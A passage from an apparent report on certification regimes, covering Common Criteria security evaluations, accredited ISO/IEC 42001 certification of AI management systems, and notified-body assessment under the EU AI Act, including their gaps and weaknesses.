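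A protection profile limits this freedom by setting the requirements for a whole category of products, such as firewalls or encrypted drives. The United States now requires products to match the profile for their category, with nothing added or left out. Elsewhere, many makers still choose one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. Common Criteria India, the Indian certification scheme, explains that a higher level means more extensive checks, not necessarily better security. A version of Windows, for instance, reached EAL 4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

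The laboratory needs accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 and a licence from the national certification scheme. Its evaluators set up the firewall by following the maker's instructions, then test each claimed function. These tests can catch obvious errors, such as a security target that lists twelve encryption options for a device that offers nine. The evaluators also search public sources for known flaws and try to exploit them. In evaluations against a protection profile, they generally assume an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Buyers who hear that experts tried to break the product probably imagine a much more capable attacker.

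The national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. It publishes the security target and a certification report, but the laboratory's full technical report stays confidential. Foreign buyers can therefore read what the laboratory was asked to check, but they have little evidence of how thoroughly it checked.

That gap is serious because the maker chooses and pays the laboratory. Review by a government body is a safeguard, but a reviewer can more easily notice a missing test than a lack of curiosity, which the search for unknown flaws depends on heavily. Patel recalls a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line.

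*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a study of the whole public record of certificates, reports that an evaluation takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. It found 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones, modest totals for more than two decades of work in many countries. The main customers are buyers who have to ask for a certificate, such as American national security agencies.

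### Issuing countries and accepting countries

Only some members may issue certificates, while the others promise to accept them and pay nothing to run a scheme of their own. There were 18 issuing schemes in March 2023. The countries that joined in 2024 and 2025, including Belgium, Ukraine and Bangladesh, all did so as accepting members. An accepting member can later gain the right to issue certificates, as Poland did in February 2023 after joining in December 2018.

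Before that happens, the existing members examine the applicant through a shadow certification. The Common Criteria Portal's *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) describes a team of at least two qualified experts who prepare, visit the scheme and write a report. They focus on how the scheme oversees its laboratories, much as peer evaluators watch an accreditation body's assessors at work. A committee of senior representatives from the member countries runs the arrangement.

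Issuing schemes also undergo periodic assessments afterwards. These are officially called "voluntary", although the Common Criteria Portal's *About The Common Criteria* describes members as scheduled for them. As in Global ACI, members judge one another, but here the members are governments, which have diplomatic reasons to avoid a public quarrel.

The losses of issuing status that the portal announced between 2017 and 2025 were voluntary. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because demand was low and its National Cyber Security Centre considered evaluating individual products less and less relevant to overall security. New Zealand, which had contributed less than Australia to their shared scheme, gave up its status in 2021. Both countries still accept other members' certificates. The absence of expulsions could mean that the admission checks work well or that governments prefer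 to let a weak member withdraw quietly.

A member may also refuse to recognize a certificate where doing so would conflict with its own law, in particular for products that protect classified information. Governments have thus kept the right to do their own checks where a mistake would harm them most.

### The narrower agreement of 2014

The original arrangement covered certificates up to EAL 4. On 8 September 2014 the members replaced it with a narrower one. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from the German cybersecurity authority BSI, the new arrangement covers assurance requirements up to EAL 2, along with the maker's procedures for fixing flaws. It also covers certificates that strictly follow a collaborative protection profile, written jointly by experts from several countries. If a firewall has an EAL 4 certificate without such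 a profile, foreign governments need to recognise the evaluation only up to EAL 2.

More thorough evaluations are harder for outsiders to compare, even though they ought to deserve more trust. At EAL 4, evaluators examine some of the source code, and much depends on which parts they read and how well they understand them. Two laboratories can follow the same method and reach very different results. The makers also wrote their own security targets, so two firewalls at EAL 4 might have been tested for different things.

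A jointly written profile reduces both problems because it fixes the requirements and spells out the tests. The members were apparently willing to trust one another's laboratories to carry out an agreed list of tests, but less willing to trust the laboratories' judgement where no list existed. Deeper evaluations are also slower and more expensive, which probably influenced the decision. Patel notes that exact conformance to a profile makes products in one category comparable but loses the graded depth of the old levels.

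A smaller group of European governments continued to recognise one another's certificates at higher assurance levels. For smartcards and similar hardware, they accepted certificates at even the highest level from members whose schemes had qualified for that work. These countries had specialised laboratories and long experience with each other, which suggests that a few states can agree to recognise high-level certificates in a narrow field even when thirty states cannot.

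### Certificates that age with each patch

A certificate can apply to a single version of a product. sec-certs, a website that grew out of the study by Janovsky and colleagues, lists a two-year American certificate for version 35.31.31 of a Trellix security program and a five-year Swedish one for version 7.4.1.1 of PrimeKey's digital signature software. Both makers could release many other versions before those certificates expired.

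When a software maker publishes a security patch, its customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or keep the certified version with a flaw that attackers now know about. Installing the patch is nearly always the better choice. A purchasing rule that requires the certified version can therefore make users less safe.

The certificate also covers only one configuration. The setup instructions are often in a separate supplement that many administrators never read. Others set the product up correctly but later enable an old encryption option for one client that needs it. Neither the device nor the certificate then indicates that the product has left its certified configuration. Patel suggests a command that would let an administrator check whether the device is still in that configuration, and some makers already supply similar tools. Requiring such a command seems worthwhile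 because it would cost little compared with the evaluation.

Assurance continuity is a procedure for carrying a certificate over to a changed product. The maker analyses the effects of the change. If the authority accepts that the change is minor, it publishes a maintenance report without repeating the full evaluation. A major change requires more work from the laboratory. Since June 2019, the arrangement has moved certificates to an archive after five years unless their validity is extended.

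Janovsky and colleagues read 25 of these updates, all for products in which a vulnerability had become known since certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to keep the feature switched off. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several rested on the claim that a flaw lay outside the evaluated boundary, but the reasoning is in an impact analysis that the public cannot read. The procedure allows certified products to change, but it is often slower than attackers, and outsiders cannot check its most important judgement.

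Cloud services are even harder to certify, because the provider may change the software every day and customers have no copy of their own to configure. The arrangement's technical community published guidance on cloud evaluations in 2024 and revised it in 2025. Certifiers could examine the process that produces each release and test occasional samples, which would make a product certificate more like a management system certificate. Alternatively, they could certify only a small stable core, which would reduce what the certificate covers. Patel adds that a machine-learning component changes version whenever its weights change, and that nobody has yet settled what a security requirement for one should specify.

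### Flaws found in certified products

Janovsky and colleagues automatically matched their certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, an American catalogue of security flaws. They found at least one known vulnerability for 88 active certificates and 274 archived ones, or about 7% of the total. This is a minimum, because the method could link only 684 certificates to products in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that share probably overstates the general rate, since a product often enters the database because somebody has reported a flaw in it.

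About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, and an evaluation can't be expected to find everything. The other 41%, which were already public, may be less damaging than they seem, because the matching ignored the last part of a version number. A flaw in version 5.1 could have been counted against the certified version 5.1.2 even if the maker had already fixed it.

The most common weaknesses, such as buffer overflows and poor checking of inputs, were much the same as in open-source software. Higher assurance levels had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), but they correlated moderately with lower average severity (−0.28). Stricter evaluation may prevent some of the worst flaws, or companies that pay for it may build better products to begin with. The study could not separate these explanations.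 It left smartcards out of this comparison because that industry rarely reports its flaws to the database.

The best-known failure involved smartcards. In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a cryptographic library from the German chipmaker Infineon that let attackers work out some users' private keys from their public ones. Chips certified at high levels used the library, and so did separately certified products that other companies had built on those chips, including Estonia's national identity cards.

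A warning sent to all EU member states in June 2017 named two affected products from a company that had built on the chip, but did not name the chipmaker. The Estonian government realised that its cards were vulnerable only at the beginning of September, shortly before local elections with online voting. Janovsky and colleagues later traced the two products to their certified chips and found more than a hundred other certificates that referred to those chips. This search still missed the Estonian card, because it used a different chip with the same library. A certificate that depends on other certificates is hard to correct if nobody keeps a full list of these dependencies.

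### The European successor

The EU has replaced its members' national schemes with a single one, the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC). The regulation that created it, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, builds on the earlier agreement among European governments. *Introducing EUCC*, by Thales, which helped develop the scheme, gives its start date as 27 February 2025. The French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later, one of them for a Thales card used in lorry tachographs.

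EUCC offers two levels, "substantial" and "high", based on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. It also opens certification to private companies more widely than most national schemes did. Both certifiers and laboratories need accreditation from a national accreditation body. For the high level, they also need authorisation from the national cybersecurity certification authority, and certifiers must undergo peer assessment at least every five years. The scheme adds the accreditation chain described earlier to the government supervision that the Common Criteria already had. *EUCC Certification Scheme*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists new documents on accreditation among the changes made since the scheme was adopted, so some of these rules are still changing.

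The national schemes could not issue new certificates from the start of March 2026, according to atsec's *One Year of EUCC*. atsec is a private company that had completed more than 238 evaluations under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes. Its Swedish certification body is now accredited and authorised for the high level. It has approved two laboratories for its certification projects, both part of the atsec group.

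One corporate group can now earn money from both the evaluation and the certification decision, even if different people handle them. Under the old schemes, a government agency made the decision. Much will therefore depend on the Swedish accreditation body and the Swedish certification authority. *Our First EUCC Certificate* describes how atsec worked closely with both while preparing for its first certificate. Peer assessors could also examine such arrangements, but on a five-year cycle, a new certifier may operate for some time before its first assessment.

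EUCC also tries to deal with the patch problem, by letting a laboratory evaluate the maker's patch procedure as part of the original certification. If a critical flaw then appears, the maker can release the patch at once while the laboratory re-examines the product. This removes the worst part of the customer's choice, provided the maker follows the procedure under time pressure. An amendment in December 2025 changed the rules on assurance continuity again and added rules for certifying a series of related products.

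EUCC certificates are not automatically recognised outside the EU, so European countries have stayed in the worldwide arrangement. atsec, for example, also holds a licence from the Swedish government scheme for work under both systems. Within Europe, demand for certificates may soon grow because of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for most digital products sold in the EU. ENISA has invited companies to join pilot evaluations that connect EUCC with the Act. The framework that governs EUCC may also change, as the European Commission presented a proposal for a new one at ENISA's *2026 European Cybersecurity Certification Conference* (2026) in April.

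## Accredited certification of AI management systems

A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, so the next patch can make it out of date. ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, avoids this problem because it covers how an organisation develops or uses AI, whatever software it runs. It also has the most complete chain of checks in the AI field. A second international standard sets rules for the certifiers, and accreditation bodies in several countries apply it. The main gap is at the top of this chain, as ISO/IEC 42001 was not among the sub-scopes on IAF's archived list.

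### What the standard asks for

An organisation that wants a certificate first decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover. It must then set an AI policy, make particular people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, act on the results, and keep checking whether its measures work. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a proposal for getting more information out of these audits, breaks the standard's seven main clauses into 159 separate requirements.

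An annex to the standard lists controls, such as procedures for managing training data. Each organisation selects controls based on its own risks and records its choices in a "statement of applicability", so two certified companies may have different controls. They may also have different roles, since ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the standard as applying to AI users, developers and providers. A bank that buys all its AI could hold the same kind of certificate as its AI suppliers.

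### From the first audit to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for auditing management systems, divides the first audit into two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the organisation's documents, learn how its system is supposed to work, and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff, watch work in progress and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe.

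The auditors classify each failure as major or minor. Before issuing a certificate, the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected every major failure. If the certifier cannot verify this within six months, it has to repeat stage 2. For minor failures, it only needs to accept the organisation's plan to correct them, so it may issue a certificate while several remain uncorrected. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

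A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and for a full renewal audit in the third. Surveillance audits always cover complaints, changes and earlier failures, but can leave out other parts of the system. If the auditors find nothing serious, the audit team leader can confirm the certificate without a second person reviewing the evidence. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced its first certificate in November 2024 and passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

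The certifier agrees the audit dates with the client, who may also object to particular auditors. The certifier can visit unannounced, for example after a complaint, but such visits are not routine, whereas they now are for medical devices. An AI company trying to deceive its auditors would therefore have some of the advantages PIP had, though it would still need convincing records for the whole period since the last visit.

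### Extra rules for AI certifiers

ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies equally to audits of quality, energy and animal feed, so it contains nothing about AI. ISO/IEC (2025) filled this gap in July with ISO/IEC 42006, about a year and a half after the standard for organisations. AWS received its first certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 was published. ISO (2025) sells ISO/IEC 42006 for 159 Swiss francs, but NABCB, India's accreditation body for certifiers, reproduces many of its clauses in a free checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*.

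The general rules already stop a certifier from advising clients on their management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 also stops it from advising its AI certification clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. For example, it could not act as a client's external data protection officer. The wider ban makes sense because an AI management system draws on all these fields, and a certifier that had designed a client's security would later have to audit its own work.

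The certifier may still teach public courses if they contain only generic information. It may also visit before the audit to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. But it may not carry out the client's internal audits, and the rules explicitly forbid getting round this by calling the work an inspection or an assessment.

A second group of rules sets minimum qualifications. Each auditor needs:

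- education or training equivalent to a university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI;
- 24 hours of training that covers AI management system audits;
- recent experience of auditing management systems, amounting to at least ten days or three full audits.

Every auditor must know something about AI, but the team can divide the more technical knowledge among its members. Together, they must understand the kind of AI and its use, such as image recognition in health care. They must also be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed.

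These rules set a useful minimum, since a security auditor with a short course and no experience of AI no longer qualifies. But one year of work "related to AI" could mean building models or buying software, which prepare an auditor very differently for judging a test of bias. Team leaders should have taken part in three AI management system audits, but three information security audits are enough for up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027. This exception was probably unavoidable, since hardly anybody could have had the right experience when the standard came out.

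The third main addition is a compulsory method for calculating how long an audit must take. The certifier may divide the total among its auditors but may not reduce it, and must add time as needed to check corrections. Certifiers compete on price, and they can easily lower theirs by spending fewer days on site. In Gujarat, auditors charged less than the measurements would have cost. A minimum time makes it harder to cut prices by skipping work, at least if the accreditation body compares the days worked with the calculated total.

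The table sets out some smaller additions that NABCB reproduces.

| Subject | General rule for management systems | Addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outsourcing | A certifier may not outsource audits to a consultancy | It may not outsource at all, though it can apparently still contract individual auditors |
| Secret material | The certifier keeps client information confidential | The client declares in advance what it will withhold, such as source code, and the certifier decides whether it can audit without it |
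| Remote audits | Evidence must be sufficient for an informed decision | The certifier must analyse the risks first and record any remote work in the audit report |
| Insurance | Arrangements must cover the certifier's liabilities | Cover must be in proportion to the clients' turnover |
| Certificate | It identifies the client, standard, scope and dates | It also gives the version of the statement of applicability and a notice that it does not authorise labels on products |

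The rule on secret material allows an audit in which nobody outside the company sees the source code or the training data. That may be reasonable for checking whether the company follows its procedures, but it would be a poor basis for conclusions about the software.

### Who accredits the certifiers

UKAS tested its approach in a pilot, with a technical advisory committee and contracted AI specialists. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to accreditation: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK (part of TÜV Nord). Another 12 were following. UKAS assessors were watching audits in Britain, the United States, China and India.

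Watching audits in four countries is a sensible precaution, because a certifier's auditors abroad may apply even excellent head-office procedures badly. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, the pilot has since ended successfully and the ordinary operations team now handles applications. UKAS has not said what the pilot found, such as how many auditors its assessors thought knew too little about AI. Publishing those findings would help other accreditation bodies, and would help buyers judge how much to rely on the accreditation.

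In the United States, ANAB accredits certifiers against ISO/IEC 42006 and its own rule. Bureau Veritas, a large inspection and certification company, announces in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that it has accreditation from Accredia, the Italian body. NABCB's April 2026 checklist is for certifiers applying for accreditation in India.

BSI, the British standards and certification company (not the German cybersecurity authority), has the most accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 so far. In November 2025 it announced that it was the first certifier accredited for the standard by both UKAS and RvA, the Dutch accreditation body. It added accreditation from ANAB in March 2026 and described itself as the first with all three (BSI, 2026).

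"Accredited once, accepted everywhere" is not literally true, so BSI had reasons to pay for a second and third accreditation. The worldwide arrangement does not oblige private buyers to accept a foreign accreditation, and many American buyers will recognise ANAB's name sooner than RvA's. The lack of a sub-scope for AI also gives buyers less reason to treat the accreditations as equivalent. UKAS has not been the national accreditation body of an EU member state since Brexit, so a Dutch accreditation is probably useful inside the EU. Marketing must play a part too, since BSI's November announcement called the AI certification landscape "crowded" and being first with three accreditations is easy to advertise.

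The extra accreditations give the buyer a little more assurance, because three teams of assessors have had a chance to notice a weakness, perhaps in different offices. But all three work from the same international standards, so they could easily miss the same weaknesses. BSI's other accreditations also don't make an audit more thorough if they had nothing to do with it.

The number of AI management system certificates is still modest compared with older standards. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers, which include ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time. Quality, environmental and workplace safety standards account for about 2.95 million of these, leaving roughly 330,000 for all the others, including information security. AI certificates are therefore at most about a tenth of the total, and probably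 far fewer. BSI research found that 26% of organisations were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but a company can align with a standard without being audited.

### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate may cover only a small part of the organisation it names. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, a group that works on AI standards and assessment, the certified organisation can be a single department. A new company may qualify before it is fully operating if its procedures are in place and it can produce evidence of them. AWS's first certificate covered four services (Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe), so customers of its other services could not rely on it.

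ISO/IEC 42006 limits how narrowly a client can define the scope of its certification. The certifier must make sure the scope includes all the significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. A company therefore shouldn't be able to certify its testing team while leaving out the people responsible for acting on the test results. It can still choose which of its AI systems to include.

Even within its scope, the certificate covers processes, not the behaviour of any model. An auditor checks whether the organisation has met its own objectives and followed its own procedures, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum accuracy. The audit also does not check legal compliance, so the certificate does not prove that a system meets the AI Act.

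Suppose a company sells software that estimates the cost of car repairs from photographs. Its procedure requires a test on 1,000 past claims before each release, and a manager may approve the release if at least 80% of the estimates are within a fifth of the real cost. In the latest test, the software's estimates are this close for 774 of the 900 fairly new cars but only 40 of the 100 older ones. The overall rate is 81.4%, so the manager approves the release.

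The auditors find a risk assessment, a written threshold, a complete test report and a signature from the right person. The company has followed its procedure and may well receive a certificate, even though the owner of an older car will get a bad estimate more often than a good one.

A capable auditor might ask why the company looks only at the average, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to know about bias and impact assessment. If the company has never considered older cars, the auditor can object that its risk assessment is incomplete. But if the company has considered them and recorded the risk as acceptable, the standard contains no figure the auditor could use to dispute that judgment.

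The management system may still help later. Owners of older cars will complain, the company must deal with their complaints, and the next surveillance audit will examine how it did so. A company without such a system might never notice that the complaints are related. So the certificate is some useful evidence that the company will eventually notice a bad product, but much weaker evidence that the product is good today.

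A related weakness is that a company can pass nearly all the requirements with practices that barely satisfy them. Surve and colleagues illustrate this with invented audit records for a company that runs self-driving vehicles. They scored how well each practice worked, for instance whether the company monitored it and improved it over time. Nearly 90% of the records conformed to the standard, but only 34% of those reached the level that the researchers called high assurance, or between 22% and 46% under other definitions. Because the data are synthetic and the researchers defined the levels themselves, these figures don't measure how real companies perform.

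### The only trust anchor?

Kuch and Kirmes call management system certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex AI models, because agreed tests for these models are largely missing. They therefore consider these certificates more important than those for other management systems, and conclude that the trustworthiness of the accredited certifiers also matters more.

This argument comes from employees of an accreditation body, which benefits if people accept it. It still has some merit, because an auditor can check whether a company restricts and monitors its model without understanding why the model gives a particular answer.

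"Only" seems too strong, though, because the repair company's customers could run the software on a few hundred of their own past claims and compare the results with the bills. An accreditation body would not accept such a trial, since another customer with different claims would get a different answer. But the customer would learn more about older cars from the trial than it could from the certificate, and a buyer often needs an answer only for its own case.

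The opposing worry is that people will read the certificate as a judgement of the AI itself. Surve and colleagues stress that conformity does not establish the safety or security of the systems an organisation runs. The sellers of certificates are less careful. BSI's March announcement presents accredited certification as a way for organisations to "demonstrate that their AI systems are developed, deployed, and managed ethically". Strictly, this describes how people handle the systems, but many readers will think an independent body has found the systems themselves ethical.

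The rules are meant to prevent this. A client may not put the certifier's mark on a product or suggest that the certifier has approved it, and the certificate must carry the notice about labels. But customers usually see a logo on a website, not the certificate. A notice in a document that PIP's patients never saw would not have helped them either. Over-reading therefore seems a more serious problem than defenders of these certificates acknowledge, although it is a reason to advertise the certificates honestly rather than abandon them.

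### Unaccredited certificates and how to check one

Any company can sell a document that it calls an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the company is not accredited, no outsider checks whether its auditors know anything about AI, whether they spent enough days on the audit, or whether a colleague wrote the policies they were auditing. It could even issue the certificate after a short video call, or with no audit at all. An accredited certifier could also cheat, but it must record how long each audit took and why, and its accreditation body can ask for those records. To cheat, it would have to forge them and hope that the accreditation body's assessors never chose to observe its audit of that client.

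An unaccredited certificate may still come from a good audit. Accreditation bodies want to watch a certifier at work before they accredit it, so every certifier has to audit some clients first. But outsiders have no easy way to tell a careful certifier's early clients from those of a careless one.

To check a certificate, a buyer can look up the certifier on the website of the accreditation body whose mark the certificate carries. UKAS, for example, lets visitors browse accredited organisations by category. The certifier's entry must list ISO/IEC 42001, because a certifier accredited for quality management may be issuing AI certificates outside that accreditation. The buyer should also check that the accreditation body is a signatory to Global ACI's arrangement, since a dishonest certifier could also invent an accreditation body.

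The buyer can next look for the certificate in IAF CertSearch, a database that IAF and its members created. Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*, reports that more than 65,000 users had opened accounts. The database can alert users when a supplier's certificate changes status, which is useful because a copy of a withdrawn certificate looks the same as a valid one. A missing entry is a warning sign, not proof that a certificate is invalid. IAF CertSearch's *Market Intelligence* acknowledges that certifiers counted in the ISO Survey may not be in the database. If the entry is missing, the buyer can ask the certifier, which must confirm the certificate's status and give the client's name, standard, scope and location, with exceptions for reasons such as security.

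These checks establish that the certificate is genuine and that someone oversees the certifier. To learn what the auditors examined, a buyer should ask the supplier for the statement of applicability and the audit report. The report gives the dates and places of the audit, the parts of the organisation covered, the failures found and any auditing done remotely. The supplier may refuse, but one that advertises its certificate should have little reason to withhold the report from a serious customer.

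## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that an AI system complies with the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and has its own procedures for assessing compliance. In some cases these procedures require assessment by a notified body, the kind of organisation that approved PIP's implants. In most cases the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) assesses its own work. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready.

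### Which systems need an outside assessor

The European Commission (2025) still quotes an estimate, made when the Act was proposed, that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements under it. Among permitted systems, those the Act classes as high-risk face the strictest rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

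Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. The first is biometrics, which includes identifying people at a distance, sorting them by their physical features and inferring their emotions. Annex I lists older EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment.

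Article 43 determines who assesses each system. The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the changes in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
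| Any other biometric system | A notified body |
| System in the other seven areas of Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit | The provider alone |
| AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | Whoever the product law requires |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Where standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications instead.

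Under these rules, every biometric provider needs a notified body until harmonised standards exist, so notified bodies have the most biometric work while they have no agreed standard to apply. Once the standards exist, providers that follow them no longer need a notified body. A certifier deciding whether to hire AI specialists and seek designation therefore faces a market that could shrink within a few years. Some providers will still want an outside assessment to reassure customers, but it is hard to predict how many.

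The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that will be used by the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. This keeps sensitive systems away from private assessors. But if the authority later found a fault in such a system, it would have to criticise its own approval.

Much of the remaining work for notified bodies will probably come from medical devices, whose makers usually need a notified body anyway. The Omnibus clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess themselves, they may still do so, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

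The Omnibus also removed machinery from this procedure. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people.

### From application to designation

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority to assess, designate and monitor notified bodies, according to the European Commission's *Article 28* page. The authority may not sell assessments or compete as a consultant. Its staff who assess an applicant may not also decide on the application. Certifiers must separate assessment from decisions in the same way.

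A member state may have its national accreditation body do the assessment and monitoring. An applicant without accreditation can offer other evidence of its competence. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. *Article 30 Notification Procedure*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article, lists the notification's required contents, including the types of AI system and the proof of competence. The Commission and other states have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not, so accreditation has a practical advantage even where it is optional.

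Kuch and Kirmes report that European accreditation bodies prefer ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, when they accredit bodies for the AI Act. The Act's third-party procedure combines an audit of the provider's quality system with an inspection of the AI system's technical documentation. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a certifier to do both, while a standard for auditors or for inspectors would cover only one. A standard for product certifiers also seems the right choice because a positive result lets the provider put the CE marking on the AI system itself.

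The general standard still needs detailed rules for particular kinds of AI. Kuch and Kirmes consider it crucial to develop certification schemes for individual sectors and technologies.

The Omnibus adds a list of codes that specify what a designation covers. Eleven are for regulated products, three for biometric systems and eight for kinds of technology. A body that wants to assess emotion recognition from video would need the code for emotion recognition and the one for images and video. Like sub-scopes in accreditation, the codes stop a body from using competence in one field to claim competence in another.

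But some codes are broader than others. Machine learning has five, divided mostly by type of data, while all generative AI shares one. A notified body that understands text generators well could perhaps obtain a designation that also covers image generators. Another code covers emerging technologies in general, including AI agents. The Commission can add codes, and the ones for generative AI and emerging technologies look like the first candidates for splitting.

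Under *Article 37*, the Commission must investigate where there is reason to doubt a notified body's competence. If the doubts prove justified, it first asks the member state to act, and it can suspend or withdraw the body's designation itself if the state does not. This gives a public institution a power that Global ACI's members exercise over one another by voting. However, the Act does not provide for joint assessments like those the EU introduced for medical device bodies after PIP, so other member states may know little about an applicant beyond what its notifying authority sends them.

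Many applicants will already be notified bodies for products. Where the product law provides for it, the Omnibus lets them submit a single application and undergo one assessment for both that law and the AI Act. The required level of scrutiny stays the same. A combined assessment could save months of duplicated work, but the assessors will need to include people who know AI. Otherwise, they may give too much weight to the applicant's long record with devices.

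### Independence, staff and fees

*Article 31*, as published by the European Commission, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system it assesses. Its managers and assessors may not help design, develop or market high-risk AI, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. The body must always have enough staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI and data. It also needs liability insurance unless the state accepts liability or does the assessment itself.

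A notified body may subcontract work only if the provider agrees, and it remains fully responsible for the result. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 33 Subsidiaries of Notified Bodies and Subcontracting* adds that subcontractors must meet the same requirements as the body. activeMind.legal's *Article 33* states that the body must keep records of subcontractors' qualifications and work for five years after the contract ends. The body must also have enough expertise to judge subcontractors' work, so a designated company with no AI staff could not subcontract everything. The provider's right to refuse a subcontractor protects trade secrets, but a provider could also use it to exclude a specialist it finds inconvenient.

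The Act makes it harder for providers to shop around for an easy assessment. A provider must declare that it has not sent the same application to another notified body. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 45*, notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. But a provider may choose any notified body designated for its kind of system, and it pays that body's fees, so it can still start with the one reputed to be most lenient.

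The Omnibus creates one exception. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can take it away immediately.

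The provider still pays the body directly. Like the factories under the experimental system in Gujarat, however, it apparently does not choose its assessor. Few systems will go through the Commission's procedure, because it mostly leaves out AI in regulated products. The procedure could still be a useful trial of assigned assessors if the Commission publishes enough about the results.

### An assessment under Annex VII

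A company that sells museums a camera system to infer visitors' emotions needs a notified body if no harmonised standard exists for the system. The notified body must use the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, which covers the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation.

The notified body first examines how the company designs, develops and tests its AI. This resembles an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but an organisation certified to that standard largely sets its own objectives. *prEN 18286*, a draft European standard published by the Greek standards body ELOT, defines quality as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. An auditor using this draft could therefore object to a risk the Act does not allow, even if the company had knowingly accepted it.

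The notified body then examines the technical documentation, including the system's purpose, data, test results and how people can oversee it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the notified body must accept. Where necessary, the body gets full access to the company's training and testing data, possibly remotely. It can also demand more evidence or further tests. If it is not satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself.

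A notified body may access the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted other reasonable ways of checking the system and explained why it needs the access. This protects trade secrets and still allows extensive testing, since an assessor can show the museum system thousands of faces and study its answers without seeing any parameters. But an assessor who wants to know why the system misreads some faces may need to inspect the model itself, and an uncooperative provider could argue for a long time that other methods remain.

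A recent experiment suggests that a notified body's power to test systems matters a good deal. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, assessed emotion recognition software for an art installation in which a film responds to the viewer's face. They rebuilt the software and worked through a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The first version lacked enough information on the race and age of the people in its data to test for fairness. Technical testing then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance and gaps in the documentation. A notified body that only read the documentation could have missed some of these problems.

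If the museum system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the body must explain what was wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the system before applying again. After approval, the body returns for periodic audits of the quality system and may retest the product. Unlike the current rules for medical devices, the Act does not require any of these visits to be unannounced.

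Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for systems in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products. The notified body can renew it after reassessing the system.

### When the software changes

Four years is a long time for an AI product, so the rule on changes may matter more than the expiry date. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

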